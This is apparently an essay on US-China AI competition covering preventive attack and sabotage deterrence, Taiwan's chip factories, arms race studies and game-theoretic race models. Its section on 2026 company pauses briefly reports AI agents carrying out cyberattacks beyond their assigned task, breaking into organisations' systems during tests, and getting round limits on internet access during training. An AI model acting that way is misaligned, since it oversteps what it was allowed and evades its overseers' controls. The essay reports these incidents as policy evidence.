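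It is doubtful that an attack would work. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND discusses possible targets, from data centres and power stations to the researchers themselves. Data centres are easy to find, and in March 2026 Iran bombed several belonging to Amazon in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But American companies have many sites and can keep copies of a model at several of them, so an attacker would have to hit many at once.

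Governments have mostly refrained from attacking even when the targets were easier. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson have shown that American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964, and sounded out the Soviet government about the idea. They decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

Taiwan's chip factories are a more tempting target for China than data centres in Virginia, because China regards Taiwan as its own territory and an attack would leave American developers with few new chips. But developers would keep the chips they already had, so the shortage would take months or years to slow American AI, and the attack would not stop a breakthrough that was only weeks away.

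An attack could lead to nuclear war. A government that thought domination by its rival would be just as bad should attack only if doing so lowered the chance of domination by more than it raised the chance of nuclear war. For instance, cutting the chance of domination from 30 to 20 per cent would not be worth a 15 per cent risk of nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman argue that a government might still try a limited attack with conventional weapons or hacking, hoping to keep the war limited too.

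Mueller suggests that China may prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal the results and put them to better use. Bombing the laboratories would defeat that plan. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Waiting seems more likely than an attack while the gap is small, especially if Chinese developers are learning as much from American models as Anthropic alleges.

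The paper's finding about monopolies is more a warning about Washington than about Beijing, because the United States is more likely to reach AGI first. A defender of the controls could answer that a government able to hold its rival back with licences needs missiles less. That is a fair point as long as the licences work. If they stopped working, a government that had come to rely on its lead might consider harsher measures.

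### Sabotage as a deterrent

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who had paid for the "AI war" advertisement two months earlier. They accept that states would want to stop a rival from dominating them with AI, and hope to use that motive to keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

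Under MAIM, a state that tried to build superintelligence alone would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly spoiling a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every state expects this, none should gain much by trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments make these steps clear to one another and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also support tight controls on AI chips. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that the idea is attractive partly because mutual deterrence would slow both sides down instead of speeding them up, as a race does.

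*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examines the comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence. An objection to the comparison is that nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas MAIM threatens an attack on a research project that has not yet harmed anyone and may look much like a commercial one.

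In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible, sees no clear point at which a state should carry it out, and thinks the arrangement would be destabilising. These problems make one another worse. If nobody can say which training run is forbidden, a cautious state may never act, and its rival will learn to ignore the threat, while a nervous state may attack a project that was never a bid for dominance.

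Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry instead that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they think would be dangerously unstable. MAIM therefore needs data centres to stay somewhat vulnerable. Ordinary security is otherwise among the least provocative things a state can do, but it conflicts with this requirement, because a laboratory that leaves itself open to Chinese saboteurs to reassure Beijing is also open to thieves.

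These objections count against MAIM as a policy more than as a forecast. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that states may drift by default into threatening each other with sabotage, and that it is very uncertain whether this situation would be stable. Intelligence services could begin sabotage without a treaty. Sabotage is also cheap and easy to deny, so a state could try it even if it thought its chances were poor. Preventive sabotage therefore seems much more likely than preventive war, though sabotage could lead to war if the victim retaliated with force.

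Some critics would rather make attacks pointless. Mazarr wants mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) borrow from Cold War planners, who made nuclear forces able to survive a first strike. An AI industry that could ride out an attack would give a rival less reason to launch one, whereas MAIM needs the industry to stay vulnerable. Mueller acknowledges in a chapter that such protection has drawbacks, since the owner pays most of the cost in advance and an attacker can pick whichever point remains weak.

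### Nuclear deterrence and the speed of AI

The case for preventive attack depends on the belief that AI could give one state a decisive advantage over another. Fearon argues in his chapter of the same collection that AI could not give a state that advantage over a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons. To do that, it would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

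A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, because nobody can rehearse such an attack. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could make the problem harder by using decoys, moving its launchers at random and keeping its control systems off outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb hidden in smuggled goods.

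Economic growth would not bring a decisive advantage either. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet the United States, with thousands more warheads, can neither safely invade it nor make it give up its weapons. If Fearon is right, neither the United States nor China has to fear that the other will conquer it after reaching AGI first, and neither has a good reason to attack to stop the other from getting there.

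Leaders may not believe this, though. Rendall and colleagues reply that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to launch in a crisis. China has more reason to worry than the United States because it has fewer warheads, only a little over 600 in 2024 by the Pentagon's estimate. Fearon accepts much of this. He considers a planned first strike unlikely but sees more danger in a crisis where each side fears the other will shoot first. He proposes making nuclear forces harder to destroy, though he admits this could mean a costly and risky arms race of its own.

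Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in the period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell how strong their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Reaching AGI faster would shorten that period. AGI might then help leaders foresee how a rival would react to a blockade or a threat, so that misreading would cause fewer crises.

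She assumes that governments can follow one another's progress, for example through published tests and the size of computing clusters. Chip controls make that harder by pushing Chinese companies towards smugglers and intermediaries.

Burdette and Demelash also reach nearly the opposite conclusion about speed. In the retitled version of their paper, a preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever moves first. The disagreement comes from different ideas of what causes war. If the cause is uncertainty, a fast and visible advance should help. But if a state attacks because it can see how weak it is about to become, better information won't remove its reason to attack. Speed would also leave less time to negotiate. Kreps's remedy therefore looks better suited to accidental crises than to preventive attack.

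### Taiwan's chip factories

The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group reported in 2021 that Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips. The share is probably lower now that TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona, but most AI developers still depend on Taiwan.

Some critics argue that chip controls weaken one of China's reasons to leave Taiwan alone. When Chinese companies could freely buy Nvidia's chips, which TSMC makes, a war that wrecked TSMC would have hurt them as well as their American competitors. Every new control reduces what China would lose in such a war. If China were cut off completely, destroying TSMC's factories would damage American AI far more than Chinese AI and narrow the gap between them.

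The cutoff is still far from complete. TSMC makes most of the chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent abroad, and it also sells China less advanced chips for phones and other products. Chinese customers provided about a tenth of TSMC's revenue in 2024. The remote-access rule of November 2026 further reduces China's stake in TSMC's factories, but that stake is still large.

Others reply that dependence on these factories still restrains everyone. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10 per cent of its output, and would cut China's output by almost 17 per cent in the first year. China's electronics industry needs Taiwanese chips for the goods it exports, whether or not it can train AI models on them. But the estimate also includes lost trade with the United States and its allies, which China would suffer even if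 the factories survived. The loss of AI chips is therefore a fairly small part of what China would risk.

China could not expect to solve its chip shortage by capturing Taiwan's factories either. The factories need parts, chemicals and engineers from abroad, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced machines if China invaded.

History also suggests that chips matter less than either argument implies. Beijing has claimed Taiwan since 1949, and TSMC was not founded until 1987. For almost forty years, China stayed on its side of the strait mainly because it lacked the ships to cross against American opposition. An invasion could still fail or lead to war with the United States. A government willing to take those risks for sovereignty would probably not change its mind over access to Nvidia's chips.

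Controls might make an invasion of Taiwan less likely if they kept AI from Chinese forces that would use it well. Fearon thinks AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack, although he guesses that AI will favour defenders overall because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. But an army can do a lot of targeting with a few hundred chips, and the controls are unlikely to stop China's from getting that many. Nuclear deterrence makes the conquest of China or the United States very unlikely, but it does not rule out a war over Taiwan. In such crises, as Fearon describes them, each side can raise the risk of nuclear war to find out which cares more.

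The factories also affect what the United States would do. As long as American companies depend on Taiwan, Washington has an economic reason to defend it, and Beijing must consider that. Each new plant in Arizona makes the American economy safer but slightly weakens that reason. This could matter as much as what China stands to lose, though it has little to do with export controls.

### The oil embargo of 1941

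People who fear that economic pressure will lead to war often cite Japan. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, and American officials then refused to release money for oil. Japan got about four fifths of its oil from the United States and had enough in stock for two years at most. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor, and its forces went on to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Several Japanese leaders doubted that their country could win a long war, but they expected its position to worsen each month.

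The political scientist Dale Copeland developed a theory that covers cases like this one in a 1996 article and a 2015 book. Many liberals say trade keeps the peace because states don't want to lose it, while many realists say dependence on foreign goods gives a state a reason to seize them. Copeland argues that either can be true, depending on what the dependent state expects. A state that expects trade to continue has good reason to keep the peace, but one that expects to be cut off may fight before it declines, even if it is still trading.

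A simplified version shows how this works. Let π be the chance that trade continues, B what the state gains if it does, and C what it loses if it is cut off. Peace is then worth

πB − (1 − π)C.

Suppose B is 5, C is 10 and a war is worth −4. Peace is the better choice only if 15π − 10 is greater than −4, so π must be above 0.4. A new restriction that lowers π from 0.5 to 0.3 would then lead the state to choose war. But if the state develops its own supply and reduces C to 3, even a complete cutoff is better than war.

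The risk would therefore be greatest when a state expects to be cut off but cannot yet manage alone. China may be in that position with AI chips. On this theory, the success of China's own chipmakers would make war less likely, although American officials generally see that success as a failure of the controls. The repeated American reversals may also have reduced the risk, since a government that has seen chip sales banned and then allowed again has some reason to expect trade to resume.

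But chips are not much like oil. Japan's navy needed a steady supply of oil to sail, while a chip keeps working for years. China's compute would probably keep growing even if the November rule worked perfectly. Beijing has also discouraged its companies from importing the H200, which the United States is willing to sell, and a government that felt it was being strangled would not do that.

China also has alternatives to war that Japan lacked. It can restrict exports of minerals that American factories need, and it has already won concessions that way. Japan could hope to capture the oil it was short of, whereas an invasion of Taiwan would probably destroy the island's chip factories or leave them unusable. The United States also has nuclear weapons now, which it did not have in 1941.

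Even the original case, the US embargo on Japan, does not clearly support the critics. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and Washington imposed the embargo because Japan kept expanding. A defender of today's controls could say that the embargo affected when Japan attacked more than whether it wanted an empire. A critic could answer that timing matters a great deal when waiting could bring a change of government or a settlement. The comparison would become more worrying if the controls grew from chips into a general attempt to shut China out of trade, because they would then threaten its food and fuel imports and most of its export industries.

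### What studies of past arms races found

Researchers have also used historical data to test whether arms races lead to war. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. He multiplied the two states' rates of growth in military spending before each dispute and counted a high product as an arms race. Paul Diehl repeated the exercise in 1983 with a stricter definition, which required both states to have raised spending by an average of at least 8 per cent a year for three years.

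| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 | 3 of 71 |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 | 10 of 74 |

Wallace's figures seem to show that arms races are extremely dangerous, while Diehl's suggest at most a weak connection to war. Wallace's method could count an arms race when only one of the two states was arming fast. He also counted each pair of states separately, so most of his 26 wars came from the two world wars. Diehl combined many of these pairs, which left 13 wars, 10 of which did not follow an arms race.

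Susan Sample compared the competing measures in 1997 and concluded that disputes were more likely to escalate when both states were building up their forces. The connection was strong before the Second World War but largely disappeared afterwards. Nuclear weapons may be the reason, which would fit Fearon's argument, but there have been too few wars between major powers since 1945 to tell.

All three researchers started from disputes that had occurred, so they could miss build-ups that deterred a dispute. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this problem in 2005 by starting from long-running rivalries. They found that arms races made disputes and wars more likely. Katzke and Futerman cite the 2005 study as evidence that arms races can cause conflict.

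This is evidence that arming and war are connected, but states also arm because they expect to fight. Two governments that want the same territory may build up their forces and then go to war over it, and the war might have come just as soon without the buildup. Researchers can account for known causes of hostility, such as a border dispute, but they cannot observe how likely leaders privately thought war was. To separate cause from effect, they would need cases of states arming for reasons unrelated to the danger of war, which are rare.

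These studies measured military spending, but chip controls restrict a rival's purchases, and most spending on AI comes from private companies. By Diehl's definition, the United States and China could impose new controls on each other every month without being in an arms race, as long as their military budgets grew slowly.

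## Whether a lead buys time for safety

Even without a war, a race between the United States and China could end in disaster if hurried developers released AI that criminals could misuse or that nobody could control. Some supporters of chip controls cite this danger as a reason for them, arguing that a country can use part of its lead to make its systems safe only if no rival is close behind. Critics reply that those in the lead rarely do this, and instead try to get further ahead, giving the rival as their reason.

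### The argument for breathing room

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to take over AI research and then improve extremely fast. During this period, developers might need to stop for six months or move much of their compute to safety research. He argued that the United States could "cash in" part of a two-year lead over China to do this, but that with a two-month lead it would have no time to spare and would almost certainly keep racing.

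Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to use its lead to get China to accept safety rules. He thought an agreement to limit AI would otherwise collapse, because a state that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he argued, it should offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return. He cited nuclear weapons as the precedent, but the history doesn't fit his argument very well. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it alone had the bomb, and the Soviet Union refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons.

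The Manhattan Project also did not slow down when it was ahead. Its scientists had feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was far from building one, but work continued at full speed, with the war against Japan as a new reason. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner's essay helps create the race it describes. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that states failed to remove the great threats of the twentieth century because they treated them as matters of national defence instead of dangers to everyone.

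Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made an argument similar to Aschenbrenner's. In early 2025 he told ChinaTalk that critics of AI laws were "absolutely correct" to say that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. He hoped export controls could create a lead, and said a country two years ahead could perhaps spend six months of that time on safety, though he admitted that the plan might be futile.

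By September 2026, he was calling on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his reasons were that AI had begun to help build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task in the Hugging Face incident. He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and that democratic governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

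The essay combined the proposed slowdown with a tougher policy on China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to act against smuggling and remote access. On this view, the controls make the slowdown feasible. Anthropic argues that export controls helped create the democracies' lead in compute, and that the democracies' main task now is to avoid wasting it.

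A lead is useful only if developers know what to do with the time. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says they don't. It argues that current methods don't produce AI that does what its operators intend, and that fixing this would take a great deal of trial and error, when the first serious error could leave no chance to try again. If this is right, a two-year lead is worth little more than a two-month one. Amodei is more hopeful. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong, and thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

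### What a slowdown would cost

The best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones. The six-month delay Aschenbrenner described would use up nearly all of that lead, and the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain is about two to four times as long as the lead itself. The United States could therefore slow down that much without falling behind only if its lead were much larger or China slowed down too.

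An American slowdown might slow China too, even if China didn't intend it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride close behind a leader to save energy. The developers train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have already tested, and pick up ideas from published research. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait longer for models to learn from, and the American lead might hardly change.

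Cutting compute would shorten the United States' lead more, but perhaps by less than people expect, because each step in ability takes several times as much compute as the last. By the Institute for Progress's figures, 16 times as much compute gives a lead of 13 months, so American companies that gave up half their training compute would lose a little over three months.

These arguments are in tension with Amodei's wish to stop distillation. If the United States blocked all copying, its lead might grow to 13 months, but Chinese progress would no longer depend on American progress, so each month of American delay would shorten the lead by a full month. If copying continues, the lead is shorter, but each month of delay reduces it by less. Either way, the United States would have some room to slow down, though probably months rather than years.

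Holding back releases is also a limited precaution. It gives testers more time and keeps dangerous tools from the public, but the companies keep building more capable models and using them internally. A later release date would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because the attack happened during a company test.

### Why close contests erode safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the first formal model of the problem, published in 2016 as *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, each developer has a given level of capability and chooses how careful to be. Its level of care is subtracted from its capability, and the developer with the most capability left wins the race.

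Suppose two developers each know how capable the other is. The leader has an advantage Δ and a level of safety s, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Each developer values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe win by its rival at 1 − h, where h measures hostility. When h is 0, a developer doesn't mind who wins, and when h is 1, it thinks defeat is as bad as disaster.

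The follower can overtake by being less careful than the leader, but only if its own safety is below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth at most about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − h). It accepts defeat only if

s(1 − h) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/h.

When the leader's advantage is 0.4 and hostility is 0.5, it can raise its safety only to 0.8 without losing the race, so the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If its advantage shrinks to 0.1, its safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. If its advantage stays at 0.4 but hostility rises to 1, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

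In the formula, a larger lead means more safety, which supports Aschenbrenner. But the formula also shows how a chip control could backfire. Suppose a control raises the leader's advantage from 0.4 to 0.5 but also makes each country more afraid of the other winning, which raises hostility from 0.5 to 0.75. The leader's safety then falls from 0.8 to about 0.67.

The result depends on assuming that a disaster is never worse than the worst kind of defeat. Some officials may see it that way, but the assumption excludes anyone who would rather lose to China than see humanity lose control of AI.

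### When both sides would rather pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption. In their model two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is again its advantage, σ is the uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, and e is about 2.718. If the advantage equals the uncertainty, so that their ratio is 1, the leader wins with probability 0.73.

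A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B is the boost from racing. If B is 1, the leader's chance of winning rises to 0.88 when it races alone. If it pauses alone, its chance falls to 0.50 and it loses its comfortable lead.

Whether it is worth the risk depends on the payoffs. A safe win is worth 1, and in the harshest version of the model a safe defeat is worth 0. A winner that paused causes no catastrophe, but a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing one, which lowers each state's payoff by C.

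Mutual pausing is stable once C, the harm of a catastrophe when a safe win is worth 1, exceeds about 2.1. The leader would join a mutual pause at a much lower C, so the threshold depends on the follower. If both states pause, the follower has a 0.27 chance of a safe win, worth 0.27. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance of winning rises to 0.50, but each win is worth only 0.85 − 0.15C on average. Racing is therefore worth 0.35 at a C of 1, so the follower races, but only 0.20 at a C of 3, so it pauses.

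The paper's formulas also show what a longer lead does:

| Leader's advantage divided by uncertainty | Leader pauses even if the follower races | Follower pauses if the leader does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the two are level) | C above 3.9 | C above 1.1 |
| 1 | C above 1.6 | C above 2.1 |
| 2 | C above 0.2 | C above 2.7 |

Two evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause once C reaches 1.1. But until C reaches 3.9, they could just as well end up racing, because each would race if it expected the other to. The model supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a large enough lead removes this problem of trust, because the leader will pause whatever its rival does.

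The same lead makes the follower less willing to stop. If both pause, a state far behind will almost certainly lose, so it has little to lose by taking the risk of racing. With a ratio of 2, the leader pauses and the follower races on across a wide range of C, from 0.2 to 2.7. Beijing's reaction to Amodei's essay is at least consistent with this. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and shut it out of global governance. China has few reasons to agree to a plan that lengthens the American lead and then asks China to slow down.

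Sharing the benefits would help more than a longer lead. If a safe defeat were worth half as much as a win, a follower at a ratio of 2 would pause once C passed 0.9 instead of 2.7. Aschenbrenner's deal includes an offer to share the benefits, but China would have to believe that the United States would still honour it after winning.

The model favours pausing partly because, in it, a pause removes all risk and somebody still gets superintelligence in the end. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject that. The result also depends on the 15 per cent risk from racing, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk and the uncertainty stayed the same, a follower at a ratio of 1 would pause only above a C of 3.1. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence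 until it is safe.

### When a leader waits for its rival

States and companies can change their minds during a race, so treating it as a single choice oversimplifies it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two companies that can adjust how fast they develop AI at every moment, from zero to some maximum speed. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced AI model gets ahead of that knowledge, and more likely as the gap grows. A disaster would permanently end both companies' profits.

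The leader weighs the extra profit from a better model against the danger it adds. If the danger is great enough, the leader races to a certain distance beyond what is safe, then stops until safety or its rival catches up. But if safety is already too far behind, it never stops, because waiting would cost too much. A leader that has raced for long enough therefore loses its reason to slow down, which is a problem for any plan to build a lead first and be careful later.

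The danger depends only on the better model, so the follower's progress brings it profit without adding risk until it catches up. The follower therefore keeps racing, and it has a reason to hurry because the leader is less willing to wait for a slow rival.

When the leader does slow down, the follower therefore catches up, and from then on both advance at the speed of safety research. Amodei wants democracies to slow down and stay ahead, which is impossible in this model because both companies have the same top speed. Chip controls might change that. If they held China's top speed below the speed of safety research, American companies could advance at the speed of safety research and still extend their lead. But that would take much stricter controls than China has faced so far.

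Whether companies pace themselves depends on how dangerous racing is. In the paper's main numerical example, only racing is stable when the average risk is below 0.5 (in the model's units), and racing everywhere stops being stable above 1. In between, the companies might race or pace. At a risk of 0.9, two companies that start level would get 0.40 each by pacing together and about 0.345 by racing. But a company with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it slows down against a rival determined to race, so it races too and gives up the better outcome over a difference of less than 2 per cent.

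Secrecy makes restraint harder. Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so one can speed up without its rival noticing. If pacing means advancing only as fast as safety does, at half of top speed, and the delay before release is six months, a company that secretly speeds up gains three months' progress at full speed. Its rival can then race too, but never catches up. When the risk is high enough, pacing survives any delay. At middling levels of risk it collapses once the delay is too long, and at low levels companies don't pace themselves even with full openness.

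Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached nearly the opposite conclusion about openness. They found that developers cut more corners when they know how close their rivals are. In their model a developer chooses only once, so learning that a rival is close can only give it more reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model a company can also respond to what it learns about its rival, and the expectation of a response deters both companies from cutting corners. This later model seems closer to relations between governments, which watch each other for years. But if AI improved as fast as Aschenbrenner expected, a response might come too late to matter.

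Amodei's embedded evaluators would reduce secrecy between American companies by telling outsiders what each was building, but not between the United States and China, whose governments would need some agreed way of checking on each other. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the two countries, but they assume that the players care only about profit. A government that feared defeat more than lost income would be harder to slow down.

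### How much one company can do alone

A national lead also matters because it could give American companies room to slow down together. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much they might gain from a common rule. He models three American companies as AI goes from automating programming to outdoing the best human scientists.

| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
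|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75 per cent |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 30 months | 47 per cent |
| Common rule, with no limit on the delay | 69 months | 6 per cent |

The companies race because each wants the prize for arriving early and bears only part of the danger its speed creates. A racing company will accept another month's delay only if that month reduces the danger by 33 times as much as a rule for all companies would require. If one company slows down on its own, its rivals slow down less or not at all, so its restraint achieves much less than such a rule would.

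By the table's figures, even one year of Amodei's "extra year or two" would remove more than a third of the risk. But the figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that the companies have no foreign rivals. Even the shorter delay, twelve months, is longer than the American lead over China, so the United States could adopt it only if it accepted falling behind or expected China to slow down too.

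The model also suggests that safety work alone will not be enough. When every company spends 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5 per cent, the companies respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54 per cent. Gan therefore expects little from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

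He assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the climb in ability, which takes only about the last three months of an 18-month race. If that is right, a country should save its lead for the end, as Aschenbrenner also suggested. But it would have to keep racing until then to hold the lead, and recognise the right moment to stop. At every earlier point, somebody could truthfully say that it would be better to stop later.

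### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its longstanding promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This policy applies the argument that a lead gives a developer time for safety work. It is also close to what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula predicts, which is that a company with no lead will take no precautions. But Anthropic and OpenAI are so evenly matched that such a rule might never lead either of them to pause.

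Both companies paused some training that summer. On 18 August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after one of its agents got round limits on its internet access during training, OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported that it had also shelved a model planned for October.

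These pauses count against the simplest version of the theory, in which close rivals never stop. They fit Fudenberg and Koh's model better. In that model, a company slows down when the danger is great enough, and the incidents gave both companies reason to think the danger was greater than they had believed. But the incidents also put the companies at risk of lawsuits and new laws, so fear of disaster may not have been their main motive.

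The summer pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, six days after it ended the hold on its largest training run. Stopping for a few weeks after an accident is much easier than giving up several months of a lead to prevent one. The pauses therefore don't show that American companies would use a lead for safety the way Aschenbrenner hoped.

Amodei's motives are also open to question. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader gains more from a mutual pause than a follower does, which gives some support to the suspicion of self-interest, although a sincere leader could easily make the same proposal.

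The response is harder to explain that way. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all supported the idea, although Musk's company was well behind. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools for pacing AI. However, support is easy to give before there are any binding limits, and Anthropic and OpenAI committed themselves to only one of Amodei's three steps, the evaluators.

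### China as a reason not to regulate

Donald Trump rejected the slowdown within days. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, adding that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

People who say a lead gives a country time for safety argue that it must get ahead before it can be cautious. Trump believes that the United States is already ahead, but he thinks caution would waste the lead. His view is the best evidence that leaders use a lead to go faster. Leaders can argue against caution whatever the size of the lead, because a close rival leaves no time for safety and a distant one might still catch up.

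But Trump does not seem to think the danger is great. He said that "very negative forces" were stirring up fears of things that would not happen. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only racing is stable when the danger is low. His refusal therefore shows that a lead is not enough to produce caution, but a more worried president might use the same lead differently.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried. They cite open letters, polls, Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several countries then set up. But most of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Public worry may have grown without changing the views of the officials who would have to agree to a pause.

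American politicians were using China to argue against regulation well before Amodei's essay. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that the United States might otherwise lose the race to China. The ban did not become law. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even if national security is all that matters.

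He says the argument depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that regulation would slow the country down, and that being faster makes the country safer. He disputes the first by citing a gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Such percentages mean little, but a lead of about half a year isn't a lasting one either. His evidence against the second is weaker. It comes largely from studies of environmental rules, which mostly found small effects on competitiveness, but nobody designed those rules to slow an industry down.

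The third assumption is the most important, and Abiri has a strong case on it. A country that removes safeguards from its own AI becomes more exposed to cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda, then to biological weapons, and eventually to systems it cannot control. Some of the attackers may work for the rival it was trying to beat. The spies whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state in 2025 used an American model to attack their targets, so better safeguards on that model would have protected Americans from China even if China had adopted none.

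This suggests that a country can take many safety measures without any lead. Protecting models from theft, checking who buys synthetic DNA and letting evaluators into a laboratory take little of a developer's time, and some of these measures also make it harder for China to catch up. Only measures that deliberately slow development, such as limits on training, use up a lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei turned to principles for legislation. He argues that the chance of an AI disaster isn't fixed, but depends on how developers build and test their systems and on whether they are willing, or required, to hold one back when something looks wrong. A federal law requiring developers to hold back such systems would normally need Trump's signature.

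## Whether controls and agreements can coexist

The United States could probably slow its AI development for only a few months before losing its lead over China, so a longer slowdown would require China to slow down too. Washington would then have to reach an agreement with a government to which it denies its best chips. In 2026 the two governments took a much more modest step, discussing the dangers of AI at three summits while the United States kept its chip controls and added a new one.

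### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation in Beijing in May and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They also set up a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations article *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* interprets this phrase as excluding chips, AI and export controls from the board's work.

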